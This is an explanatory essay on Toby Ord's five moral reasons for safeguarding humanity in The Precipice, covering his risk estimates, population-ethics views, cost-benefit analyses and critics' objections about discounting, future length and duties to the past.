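# Toby Ord's five moral foundations for reducing existential risk

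## What Ord argues and why he gives five reasons

*The Precipice: Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity* is a book by Toby Ord, an Australian moral philosopher at the University of Oxford. It came out in March 2020. Ord's earlier work dealt with global health and poverty. He founded Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge money to highly effective charities, and co-founded effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways of helping others. In the book he turns to dangers that could end humanity's prospects altogether: what they are, how likely they are and what people could do about them. The second chapter is about ethics. In it Ord offers five distinct kinds of moral reason for safeguarding humanity, which he calls moral foundations. (The phrase has no connection with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory of the same name.)

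The title of *The Precipice* is Ord's name for the period of history that began with the first atomic bomb test in 1945. In a 2019 talk in London, he compared humanity to a traveller who comes through a mountain pass and finds that the only way on is a crumbling ledge. He thinks the period can last a few centuries at most, because humanity will either reduce existential risk or succumb to it. His first goal is a state he calls existential security, in which the risk is low and stays low. Only then would humanity need to work out which future is best, in a stage he calls the long reflection. This order makes the moral case easier to accept, because people who disagree about what a good future looks like can still agree that losing the chance of one would be a mistake.

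### What counts as an existential catastrophe

In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about his book *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", and an existential risk as the risk of such a catastrophe. Long-term potential means the set of futures that remain open to humanity, including those that depend on technology not yet invented. Ord pictures these futures as a huge cloud of trajectories, some of them extraordinarily good. An existential catastrophe permanently leaves humanity with only a small set of poor ones.

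An existential catastrophe can happen in three ways. If humanity goes extinct, the only future left is whatever would happen on a planet without people. If civilisation collapses and cannot recover, the survivors live in what Ord calls a "world in ruins", where the environment is too damaged for anyone to rebuild. In a permanent dystopia, which he calls a "world in chains", a totalitarian regime rules the whole planet and can keep itself in power indefinitely.

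Ord counts a catastrophe as existential only if the damage is permanent. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of the people in Europe, and possibly one in ten people worldwide, but civilisation survived, so Ord does not count it. Even a global collapse to life before farming would not qualify if the survivors' descendants could recover. Ord thinks they probably could, since they would still have crops, livestock, ruins full of usable metal and the knowledge that people had built cities before.

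Ord uses "humanity" broadly, to include any rightful heirs that could fulfil the same potential, whether they are a species that evolves from ours or artificial minds. He does not think that only humans matter, but he puts them at the centre because, as far as anyone knows, no other creature can weigh moral reasons and act on them. The prospects of other species therefore also depend on human choices.

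### The five foundations

Ord traces the importance of preventing such a catastrophe to five sources:

1. The present: a catastrophe would cut short or ruin the lives of the people alive when it struck.
2. The future: it would cost the world everything that later generations could have experienced and achieved.
3. The past: it would fail the earlier generations who built what people now enjoy and relied on their heirs to hand it on, in what Edmund Burke called a partnership of generations.
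4. Virtue: a humanity that gambles with its whole future lacks civilisational virtues, meaning traits such as prudence and patience that Ord ascribes to humanity as a group agent, much as people ascribe aims and decisions to a state or a company.
5. Cosmic significance: Earth may be the only home of intelligent life, in which case nothing else in the universe could understand it or deliberately steer events towards what is good.

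Ord associates the reason from the future with longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. This reason also depends more than the others on the disputed ethical question of whether adding a happy person to the world makes it better.

### Three views about adding people

Suppose an island community can found a second settlement without affecting the people already on the island. Ten people will be born in the settlement who would otherwise never have existed. Nine of them will have good lives, each worth 10 units of wellbeing. The tenth will suffer throughout a life worth minus 20 units.

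Under total utilitarianism, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, so adding happy lives makes the world better. The nine good lives contribute 90 and the bad one takes away 20, so the settlement improves the world by 70.

On the person-affecting view, outcomes matter only through their effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. The settlement is therefore neutral on this view, because the islanders are neither better nor worse off and the ten settlers are not people who will exist anyway.

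According to the procreation asymmetry, adding bad lives makes an outcome worse, but adding good lives does not make it better. On this view, the nine good lives add nothing and the tenth takes away 20, so the settlement makes the world worse. Many people adopt this view because the strict person-affecting view gives no weight to the tenth settler's misery, which is hard to accept.

The same disagreement carries over to extinction. If everyone alive chose to have no children and lived out a contented life, a total utilitarian who expects future lives to be good on balance would see an immense loss. On the person-affecting view, nothing would have gone wrong. On the asymmetry, the end of births may even be an improvement, since some of the missing lives would have been bad. Ord told the Future of Life Institute that a catastrophe could meet his definition without being bad for anybody alive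 at the time, for instance if people painlessly disappeared at the end of their natural lives, but that almost every realistic scenario would be terrible for them.

### Why Ord wanted more than one argument

A case for reducing existential risk that rests only on total utilitarianism will not persuade a reader who rejects that theory. Ord noticed that it also often failed to persuade people who could find no fault in it. In its technical form, the argument multiplies a small probability by a very large population. If the future could contain 10<sup>30</sup> people, then lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth 10<sup>24</sup> lives in expectation, more than any ordinary good deed could match. Ord told the Future of Life Institute that he had always found this "a bit like a trick". He compared it to a proof that zero equals one, where the listener suspects a faulty step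 but cannot point to it. He said that people from the humanities were actively alarmed that anybody would make moral decisions on such grounds.

Ord criticized the multiplication but kept the appeal to the future. In the same interview he said that the long-term future was the reason that moved him most, and that one could reach it intuitively, for example by looking back over the 200,000 years of human history and imagining a comparable distance ahead. He wanted a set of justifications drawn from principles that many people already hold, and said it was enough "if any one of these arguments works for you".

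Ord openly aimed to persuade. When Nathan Labenz remarked on the emotional language in an interview after the London talk, Ord replied that he wanted a case that was "compelling and, in retrospect, obvious", one that readers would come to think they had always believed. He preferred this to a contrarian argument that they had been wrong. But he had not gone through everything that everyone believes, and had kept to reasons he found compelling himself.

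The list is therefore a selection by one philosopher with a known outlook, not a survey of the world's moral traditions. None of the five reasons is religious, for example. The reasons also don't appeal to everyone. When Labenz asked about people who think humanity should die out and leave the Earth to plants and animals, Ord answered that the book had only a little on that, depending on what had led a person to the view.

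Ord gives the five reasons unequal weight, writing in the second chapter that he is most confident in those rooted in the present and the future. In the Future of Life Institute interview he called the present the most obvious source of concern, and in London he said that the case based on the future inspired him most. The past, virtue and cosmic significance matter more to his claim that concern for humanity's survival spans more than one school of moral thought. The list alone does not show whether the five reasons together make a stronger case than the best of them.

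Although Ord gives five reasons to reduce existential risk, he does not say that everyone should work only on that. He told the London audience that effective altruism would be much worse if it specialised in one area. The advances and royalties from his book go to organisations working to secure the long-term future, while he gives from his own income to global health.

### Where the arguments came from

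Most of this material appeared earlier in the debate about nuclear weapons. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), the American writer Jonathan Schell argued that a nuclear war that ended the species would kill everyone alive and also prevent all future generations from existing. Ord quotes Schell's comparison of human extinction to a death in the cradle.

A year later, the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated the loss in an essay in *Foreign Affairs*: if humanity lasted another ten million years at a steady population, some 500 trillion people might be yet to be born. He listed culture, science, the evolutionary history of the planet and the significance of our ancestors' lives as other possible measures of what extinction would destroy. Several of Ord's foundations already appear in that essay. Ord also adopted Sagan's view of the period, that humanity was growing powerful without growing commensurately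 wise. He discussed this view with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, an interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours. There he also said that Sagan's conceptual work resembled that of the philosopher Derek Parfit, Ord's mentor, who compared a war that kills nearly everyone with one that kills everyone. Ord credits Sagan, along with the astronomer Martin Rees and the physicist Max Tegmark, for the idea of humanity's cosmic significance.

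Nick Bostrom, whose account of existential catastrophe Ord follows, had also looked beyond utilitarianism. Most of Bostrom's "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013) argues from the expected value of future lives, but a short passage considers other ethical views. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who would base concern for the future on a commitment to humanity as a vast shared project. He then suggests that people may have duties to preserve what their ancestors left them and pass it on to their descendants, and notes that many religious believers would deplore the destruction of God's creation. Bostrom did not develop these points at length, whereas Ord made the alternatives part of his main argument.

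When Wiblin (2017) interviewed Ord for *Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters*, the book was still under way, and Ord already had five arguments, though not quite the same five. He began with the wellbeing of future people, then treated humanity's future achievements in art and science as a separate argument for those who think that happiness is not what matters. The other three were the partnership of generations, virtue and cosmic significance. He mentioned the deaths of people alive at the time only in some opening remarks about why extinction seems intuitively bad. By the time of the London talk, Ord had merged wellbeing and achievement into a single reason based on the future and made the present a separate reason. The change helps readers who doubt that adding happy people makes the world better, because they can now start from people who already exist.

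Ord also told Wiblin that he thought the variety mattered because some people who questioned the importance of extinction were "pretty much just thinking about the well-being of the future generations". They had not realised, he said, that reasons from many ethical traditions "converge" on the same conclusion.

### The one-in-six estimate

The five reasons concern how bad an existential catastrophe would be, not how likely one is. In 2020 Ord estimated the likelihood at about one in six over the following hundred years.

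Ord attributes very little existential risk to natural causes. *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If natural events had carried even a 1 per cent chance of extinction in each century, the odds of surviving this long would have been roughly two in a billion. Ord estimates the total natural risk at about one in 10,000 per century. He puts nuclear war and climate change at about one in 1,000 each, engineered pandemics at one in 30, and unaligned artificial intelligence, meaning highly capable systems whose aims conflict with human interests, at one in ten. His total also includes dangers that nobody has yet identified.

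These figures are Ord's judgements, and he said in London that they were "not probabilities I expect all readers will come to". He built up the figure for AI from two estimates. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he saw about a 50 per cent chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity within the century, and a 20 per cent chance that, if they did, they would lose control of their future. Multiplying the two gives 10 per cent.

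The total also refers to existential catastrophe in all three forms, which later accounts have sometimes obscured. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023) refers to extinction in its headline but uses Ord's own term in the text. It describes the estimate as influential and mentions that the Australian politician Andrew Leigh had recently brought it up in a speech.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord discussed whether the risks had risen or fallen but declined to give new numbers. He said the old ones were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and "none of them have moved that far".

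| Source of risk | Ord's estimate in 2020, for the next 100 years | Ord's view of the change by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up |
| Pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Mixed |

Climate risk fell because the worst emissions path had become implausible and scientists had narrowed their estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Nuclear risk rose because Russia invaded Ukraine, the last arms control treaty between the United States and Russia was nearing its end, and funding for work on arms reduction collapsed. On AI, Ord weighed the race between large companies against the new attention from governments.

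Ord's later remarks on AI suggest that one part of his 2020 calculation has changed. In July 2026 he told Wiblin that his median date for transformative AI was 2038, meaning systems that are capable of taking over the world and that at least double the pace of scientific progress. That implies a chance above 50 per cent for the whole century, whereas in 2020 he put it at 50 per cent. If the 20 per cent chance of losing control stayed the same, multiplying the two would now give more than one in ten. However, the 2020 and 2026 estimates don't use identical thresholds for AI, and the chance of losing control may also have changed.

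The exact size of the risk matters more for some of the moral reasons than for others. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues in 2020 that someone could put the total risk at only 1 per cent and still find the case for action strong, though they should then expect the dangerous period to last much longer. A reader who counts the whole future among the stakes can easily accept this, but one who counts only people alive today has to compare the risk with other threats to those people, and the difference between one in six and one in a hundred matters a good deal to that comparison.

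## The reasons drawn from people alive now and people yet to be born

### The deaths of everyone alive

Almost any existential catastrophe in the next hundred years would be a disaster for the people alive at the time. In the second chapter of *The Precipice*, Ord writes that a nuclear winter, an engineered pandemic or a war with new weapons could cut seven billion lives short, many through starvation, burns or disease. He thinks nobody needs a moral theory to see why that matters. People already work hard to prevent disasters that kill thousands or millions, and billions of deaths would be far worse. Ord argues that if astronomers found an asteroid with a more than 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity later this century, nobody would seriously debate whether to build a defence. He concludes that people neglect existential risk mainly because they don't yet believe in it.

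The reason drawn from people alive now is a reason to prevent mass death rather than extinction as such, so it does not apply to the exception Ord concedes, a painless extinction in which everybody chooses to have no children.

About 8.2 billion people are alive, so a 0.1 percentage point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone would prevent 8.2 million deaths in expectation. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimated in 2021 that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. By that standard, a measure that achieved this reduction would save lives for less money than bed nets if it cost less than $41 billion.

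### What a government should pay

Governments pay far more than $5,000 to save a life. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley use the United States government's own methods to assess a large programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine Ord's estimates of 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war to get a 17 per cent risk per century, or about 1.85 per cent per decade. The nuclear figure is much higher than Ord's estimate for a nuclear war that destroys humanity's potential. On these estimates, an American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

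Shulman and Thornley project that the programme would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. Most of the money would go on biosecurity, including vaccines, protective equipment and a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens. They assume it would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. American agencies value such savings by studying how much people will pay, or give up in wages, to avoid a small risk of death. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7 per cent a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion, still well above the cost. Counting only Americans already alive reduces it further, to about $517 billion.

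In the same chapter, Ord worries that a country that looks after only its own citizens will undervalue protection from existential risk, because the whole world benefits from it. He reckons that the United States would see about a twentieth of the true benefit. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, even that share is enough to justify the programme.

The weakest part of the calculation is the estimate that the programme would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and judge that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate, but they don't defend either figure in detail. To break even on their most cautious assumptions, the programme has to remove about a thirtieth of the risk they estimate. If the real risk is ten times lower, it has to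 remove about a third, which is much harder to believe. They also treat Ord's whole 10 per cent for AI as a risk of mass death, although his figure includes futures in which people survive under a permanent dystopia.

The case for the pandemic measures is stronger because it doesn't depend on these estimates. COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion by one estimate, so lowering the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth about $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures cost.

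Dividing the $400 billion by the expected number of lives saved shows how much the verdict depends on who is paying:

| Reduction in risk over the decade | Cost per American life saved | Cost per life saved worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | $2.2 million | $80,000 |
| 0.5 percentage points | $440,000 | $16,000 |

All four figures are far below $7 million, so a government that already spends that much per life saved on road safety has good reason to fund the programme. But they are all above $5,000, so a donor who cares equally about everyone alive, and only about them, would do better to buy bed nets for as long as money can still save lives at that price. The best measures within the programme may be more cost-effective than its average, but the interests of people alive now do not, on their own, obviously make existential risk the top priority for charity.

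Shulman and Thornley nevertheless think governments should rely on this argument rather than the one about future generations. If the loss of future generations is overwhelmingly bad, they argue, a government should impose extreme sacrifices on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would never accept that. Ord has replied that our duties to future people can be limited even if they matter as much as people alive now, just as the equal worth of foreigners does not oblige a country to give away everything it has. He suggests spending perhaps 1 per cent of gross world product in the longer term.

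### Parfit's two wars

The interests of people alive now cannot explain why it should matter so much whether a few people survive. Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. According to The New York Review of Books, Parfit guessed that most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He thought that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

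If only people alive today counted, most people would be right to see a bigger difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of humanity than between that war and one that kills everyone. The first war kills about 8.1 billion people, and the second kills only 82 million more. But in Ord's version of the story, the survivors of the first war rebuild after centuries of dark ages, while the second war leaves nobody to rebuild. Ord told the Future of Life Institute that a typical species lasts about a million years and that *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000. The Earth should stay habitable for complex life for at least another 500 million years. If humanity lasts even a fraction of that time, nearly all the people who will ever live are still to come, along with most of what they will discover and create.

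When Ord was young, he tried to console himself by thinking that extinction might not be bad, since nobody would be left to suffer from it. He later recognised this as a version of the Greek philosopher Epicurus's argument that death is not bad for us because we are not there to experience it. Ord answers that stepping into traffic would be bad for him because it would shorten his life and leave less good in it. In the same way, extinction this century would cut short the life of humanity.

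Someone who dies in traffic loses the years they had ahead, but if humanity ends, the people who would have lived later never exist, so it is less clear who has lost anything. Ord's argument from the future therefore needs two further claims, that people matter equally whenever they live and that it matters whether they ever exist.

### Whether later people matter less

Ord defends the first claim by comparing time with distance. He would care as much if his wife fell ill at a conference in Kenya as if she fell ill at home in Oxford, and the wellbeing of strangers matters equally in both places. People have special duties to their families and neighbours, but distance alone doesn't create or remove a duty, and Ord thinks the same is true of time.

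Economists usually give less weight to later benefits. At a common discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the entire future is worth only about 20 times as much as next year, and everything after 2100 is worth less than next year alone. Ord accepts discounting for money, which is more useful the earlier one has it, but he objects to discounting wellbeing itself. If wellbeing were discounted at 5 per cent, sparing one person a headache in a million years would be more important than saving a billion people from torment in two million years.

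Even a discount rate of 1 per cent a year has odd results. It makes an older brother matter more than a younger one with an equally long and happy life. It also makes an event 10,000 years from now about 21,000 times as important as the same event 11,000 years from now, and Ord doubts that anyone has that intuition.

These examples make a convincing case against discounting wellbeing by date, but people can care less about the distant future in other ways. In *Against Longtermism* (2022), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel starts from the special concern for particular people that Ord also accepts. A parent can care intensely about a child, somewhat about possible great-grandchildren and very little about descendants sixty generations away. Because this concern is for individuals and societies, it does not lead to the absurdities about headaches and brothers.

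Giving distant people less weight does not make the distant future negligible. If each distant person counted for only a thousandth as much as a person alive today, a future population a million times larger would still outweigh the present one. To avoid this conclusion, Schwitzgebel would have to deny that slight concern for each of many people adds up to a large concern, or doubt that so many people will ever live.

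### Whether the argument needs total utilitarianism

Total utilitarianism supports the second claim, that it matters whether later people exist, but the person-affecting view and the procreation asymmetry do not. Ord finds views that are indifferent to extinction implausible, partly because it is hard to explain on such views why people today should avoid ruining the climate for later generations. But he also argues that the disagreement hardly matters in practice, because on all but the most implausible views it is immensely important to save future generations from an irrevocable collapse of civilisation. Most things that threaten extinction also threaten such a collapse, so nearly everyone has a reason to prevent them.

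In *Why I think The Precipice might understate the significance of population ethics*, Michael Aird agrees with Ord's priorities but raises three objections to this shortcut.

Aird's first objection is about scale. Suppose that a permanent collapse leaves 10 million people in each generation, with lives worth 4 units of wellbeing, instead of 10 billion people with lives worth 10. If we count only the harm to the 10 million who exist, the loss is 60 million units per generation. A total utilitarian also counts the people who will never exist and puts the loss at nearly 100 billion, over 1,600 times as much. Someone who counts only the smaller loss might reasonably prioritize helping animals now, which has more predictable results.

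Aird's second objection is that the asymmetry may give no reason to prevent a collapse for the sake of people in the collapsed world. The asymmetry counts only against creating bad lives, and these people might still have lives worth living. A supporter of the asymmetry should worry instead about dystopias full of suffering.

Third, Aird doubts that whatever threatens extinction usually also threatens a permanent collapse. After a collapse, humanity might well recover or die out within a few thousand years.

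The third objection is especially awkward for Ord, because he too thinks that civilisation would probably recover. The more likely recovery is, the less the shortcut achieves, because fewer collapses are permanent. The shortcut may work better for AI, the largest risk on Ord's list, where the alternative to extinction could be "a deeply flawed or dystopian future locked in forever", a fear of Ord's that McNicoll (2021) quotes in *Toby Ord The Precipice*, a review of the book. If life in that future were bad enough, it would count as bad even under the asymmetry. It still would not under the strict person-affecting view, because a dystopia or a collapse would change who is born, and people who would not otherwise have existed are no worse off because of it.

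There are also views that do value extra happy lives but don't simply add them up. Average utilitarianism, for example, ranks outcomes by the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. It might seem to give little weight to the size of the future, since a trillion people can have the same average as a thousand. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that this changes when a large number of beings exist whatever people now do. Call that number Z and their average wellbeing c. Adding *n* people with wellbeing *w* raises the overall average by

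n(w − c) / (Z + n).

If Z is tiny, the fraction n/(Z + n) is close to 1, and the size of n makes almost no difference. If Z is much larger than n, the average rises almost in proportion to n, so twice as many happy people do nearly twice as much good. Average utilitarianism then behaves like a theory that adds up lives, except that it counts each life only by how far it exceeds c.

Tarsney and Thomas argue that Z is large because it includes past animals. Even counting only mammals, and giving each one less weight for its smaller brain and shorter life, they estimate that Z is over 10<sup>13</sup>. In one example, they compare securing a future of 10<sup>17</sup> people with raising the wellbeing of everyone alive by half. Average utilitarianism rates the first as about twice as good as the second if there is no background population, but about 4,000 times as good if there are 10<sup>13</sup>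 background lives.

An average utilitarian could reply that past animals are irrelevant to decisions about the future. Tarsney and Thomas answer that ignoring them gives up the aim of making the world as a whole better, and that people deciding at different times could then work against each other despite sharing the same values. The result also depends on future people being better off than the background average. If the universe is full of flourishing alien civilisations, human survival could lower the average and count as a loss. The result doesn't apply to the person-affecting view or the asymmetry, because it concerns only theories that rank outcomes by how many beings live at each level of wellbeing. The argument from the future therefore doesn't require total utilitarianism, but its full strength still depends on a view on which additional good lives make the world better.

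### How much future there is to lose

Even a total utilitarian needs to know how long humanity is likely to last. Ord's book includes a simple model of this, which David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, uses to challenge the case for an astronomical loss. Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth *v*, and that every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)<sup>2</sup>, and so on. Adding up the expected value of all future centuries gives

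v(1 − r) / r.

At Ord's estimate of one in six, the future is worth 5v. If people eliminated the risk for this century only, the future's value would rise to v/r, which is 6v. The gain is the value of one century, and it would be the same at any other level of risk. A higher risk means there is more danger to remove, but also that humanity will probably not last long afterwards, and the two effects cancel out.

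In this model, lowering the risk from one in six by 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.006v, or about seven months of life for everyone on Earth, which adds up to nearly 5 billion years. By comparison, preventing 8.2 million deaths saves about 330 million years of life if each victim would have lived another 40 years. So the future still adds a lot to the argument, but far less than the factor of millions or more that seemed possible given how long Earth will stay habitable.

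Thorstad tries several ways of making the stakes larger. If the value of each century grows steadily, so that the tenth is worth ten times as much as the first, then lowering a 20 per cent risk this century by a tenth is worth only half as much as the present century. If every century has the same value, lowering the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth about five-ninths of a century. The stakes do become much larger if risk falls steeply after a short period of danger. The table gives Thorstad's figures for lowering this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent, measured in centuries of human life.

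| Risk per century once the danger has passed | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Ord expects something like the bottom left of this table, because he thinks that humanity's wisdom can catch up with its power. Thorstad thinks this explanation lacks detail. Uniting the world's countries, for instance, would make governments care about everyone's safety and not just their own citizens'. But reducing the risk would become at most twenty times as important to the government of a country with 5 per cent of humanity, and Thorstad thinks the risk would have to fall far more steeply than that change could achieve. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but probably not from a hostile AI or an engineered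 disease that could travel with them.

Schwitzgebel expects the risk to rise because better technology will give more people the means to cause a catastrophe, and groups that take dangerous shortcuts may outcompete cautious ones. If the risk stays at even 1 per cent per century, humanity's chance of lasting a million years is less than one in 10<sup>43</sup>.

Ord is right that such a high risk cannot last, because at one in six per century humanity has only about a 16 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years. But that does not make it likely that the risk will fall before humanity ends. His better reply is that people can work towards existential security. He told the Future of Life Institute that avoiding disaster would not be very hard if humanity could act as a single player, and that the way forward is to build institutions that help countries decide in their common interest. This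 plan is plausible, but that does not show it will succeed.

Ord's argument can hold even if the risk is unlikely to fall after this century. Suppose the risk falls to one in 10,000, Ord's estimate for natural risks alone. Eliminating this century's one-in-six risk would then add about 1,667 centuries to humanity's expected future. If there is only a 1 per cent chance of such a fall, and the risk otherwise stays at one in six, the expected gain is still nearly 18 centuries. When a reader made a similar point in a comment on Schwitzgebel's essay, Schwitzgebel accepted that a 1 per cent chance of lasting safety might be reasonable, and that the argument from continuing risk could not then succeed alone.

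Schwitzgebel also argues that nobody knows which actions today would help people a million years from now. A nuclear war that nearly destroyed humanity might even improve its long-term chances by delaying more dangerous technologies and frightening the survivors into caution. Such a war would still be terrible for people alive now, their children and their grandchildren, which Schwitzgebel considers reason enough to prevent it.

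## The reasons drawn from the past, from virtue and from humanity's place in the universe

Ord is less confident in his other three reasons. They aren't based on the number or happiness of future people, so they could persuade someone who thinks that adding happy people doesn't improve the world.

### The debt to earlier generations

In 1790 the statesman Edmund Burke described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born, because the goals of science and art take many generations to reach. Ord points out that if each generation had to learn everything afresh, nobody could make even a crude iron shovel. People today inherit the work of about 100 billion others over 10,000 generations. Ord sees in this inheritance four reasons to protect humanity: to pass on to later generations what nobody can repay to earlier ones, to keep faith with people who began projects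 they could not finish, to preserve the valuable things they left, and to repair the wrongs they did.

When his daughter was born, Ord realised how much his parents had done for him. He thanked them and apologised that he could never do as much in return. They told him that people don't pay their parents back but pass it on. In the same way, nobody can repay the dead, but each generation can help the next as earlier ones helped it. Ord told the Future of Life Institute that a generation that broke this chain would be the worst of all 10,000 generations.

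Many people feel such a debt, but its size is hard to say. Most of the dead were earning a living or raising their own children, and nobody alive today asked for the results. A duty to treat the next generation well also doesn't imply that there should be one, just as parents' duty to feed the children they have doesn't imply that anyone must have children.

### Whether extinction would wrong the dead

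Some philosophers hold that an act cannot be wrong unless it wrongs somebody. On this view, letting humanity die out would seem to be permissible if everyone alive freely agreed to it, because the living would have consented and no future people would exist to be wronged. Kaczmarek and Beard (2020) argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that extinction would still wrong the people who gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity.

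They give the example of Michael, who donates part of his liver to a sick stranger called Jeff, at the cost of ten years of his own life. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Kaczmarek and Beard think that Jeff has wronged Michael by wasting his sacrifice. Their argument about extinction has three premises:

1. Earlier people made great sacrifices that went beyond their duty, and reasonably expected them to make a greater good possible for others.
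2. Anyone who benefits from such a sacrifice and fails to promote that good wrongs the person who made it.
3. Extinction would cut off much of the good that these sacrifices made possible.

Michael is presumably still alive when Jeff wastes his gift. To cover our ancestors, the argument must also assume that people keep their claims on others after they die. Epicureans would deny this, because they think nothing can affect someone who no longer exists. But if Michael had died on the operating table, Jeff's drinking would seem no better, and perhaps worse. Most people also think they should keep a promise to a dying friend, even if nobody else knows about it. These judgements suggest that people can wrong the dead, although a sceptic could say they only show what we think of Jeff's character.

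Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, raises a different objection to the argument, that nobody can betray a trust they never agreed to. If someone gives their neighbours a million dollars in the hope that they will start a college fund, and the neighbours buy a new kitchen instead, she sees no betrayal. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, reply that the neighbours do betray a trust but may have a good enough justification. The giver trusted them to respond to moral reasons, and that kind of trust needs no agreement.

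Kaczmarek and Beard accept that such duties have limits. Nobody has to make a greater sacrifice than the benefactor made, and duties to the past should broadly fit the long-term interests of the living. These limits weaken the argument in the case Kaczmarek and Beard want to condemn, where nobody wants children. Humanity could then continue only if many people bore and raised children against their wishes, which may be a greater sacrifice than the duties require. If so, extinction would wrong the dead to some extent but would not be wrong overall.

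Finneron-Burns also objects that the argument assumes people benefit from coming into existence with good lives. Kaczmarek and Beard say they use this assumption only to measure how much the sacrifices achieved, and that the living owe the duty itself to the dead. They add that people are grateful to Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet officers who helped avert nuclear war, even though many people alive today would not exist if war had broken out. They admit this will not satisfy someone who insists that something can be good for a person only if it is better for them than the alternative.

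The first premise is a more serious weakness, because few of the dead made their sacrifices for the distant future. A mother who went hungry so that her children could eat achieved her aim when they grew up. Kaczmarek and Beard can reply that a sacrifice always becomes more worthwhile as more good comes of it. But then the duty never ends, and even if humanity died out after a billion years, it would still leave some of that good undone.

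### Projects that humanity has not finished

Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, sets aside the debt to the dead but keeps the idea of unfinished projects, which comes from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. Bennett saw no duty to create happy people but felt it would be a shame if an exciting story stopped before its long-term endeavours were complete.

Knutzen's main example is science, which aims at a systematic understanding of nature. This work takes several lifetimes, and each generation carries it further. Art has no comparable end point, so people can continue it but cannot complete it. Knutzen adds that finishing a project matters only if the result is worth having, so partial progress is not by itself a reason to finish.

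To separate this kind of value from wellbeing, Knutzen compares two futures in which people are equally well off on average. In one, humanity reaches its full cultural potential and then ends. In the other, humanity lasts longer and so has more total wellbeing, but its culture barely develops. Knutzen finds the shorter future more meaningful and thinks this is some reason to prefer it.

A critic might object that if such progress makes nobody better off, it seems as pointless as a vast pattern of lights that people form across the Earth when nobody is in space to see it. Knutzen replies that scientists pursue something valuable, that taking part gives their lives meaning, and that the critic simply assumes that only wellbeing matters.

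Kaczmarek and Beard argue that the living owe something to particular people, and that this duty has no natural end. Knutzen's argument doesn't require anyone to have sacrificed anything, and the reason it gives lasts only until the work is done. If scientists completed their task next century and no other worthwhile project remained, it would give humanity no reason to continue. Knutzen accepts this because there may be other reasons to avoid extinction. The argument is easier to defend because it doesn't require the dead to have claims or extra lives to have value, but it justifies a much shorter future than the one Ord hopes for.

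### Preserving what exists and repairing past wrongs

Some philosophers think that people should respond to valuable things by protecting and cherishing them, rather than by producing as many as possible. In his London talk, Ord said that extinction would ruin every cathedral and temple, erase every poem in every language and destroy every cultural tradition. People who try to save a dying language are acting on a similar reason to protect something valuable.

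The philosopher Johann Frick, whom Kaczmarek and Beard quote, imagines a world in which each generation vanishes without a trace before the next is born. The species survives, but it has no history, no traditions and no relationships between parents and children. If that world has lost much of what makes humanity valuable, humanity's value depends partly on what its members pass on.

The argument from preservation should appeal to people who doubt the value of extra lives, because it protects things that already exist. But it fits awkwardly with Ord's broad use of "humanity", which includes artificial heirs who might achieve wonderful things but care nothing for our poems. Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that whether and how we should prevent extinction often depends on what we mean by humanity, which depends on what we value about humans.

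Under some moral theories, preservation is not a reason to prevent extinction. Contractualists judge an act by whether the principles behind it could be justified to each person. Finneron-Burns (2017) takes this approach in *What's wrong with human extinction?* and argues that the loss of civilisation doesn't count against extinction, but that the pain, deaths and psychological trauma of existing people do.

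Ord's fourth reason from the past is that extinction would end humanity's chance to make amends. People could no longer restore the ecosystems they had damaged, or acknowledge the persecution, theft of land and genocide that some groups inflicted on others. Knutzen objects that past injustice gives people reasons to put things right if humanity continues, but no reason to ensure that it does.

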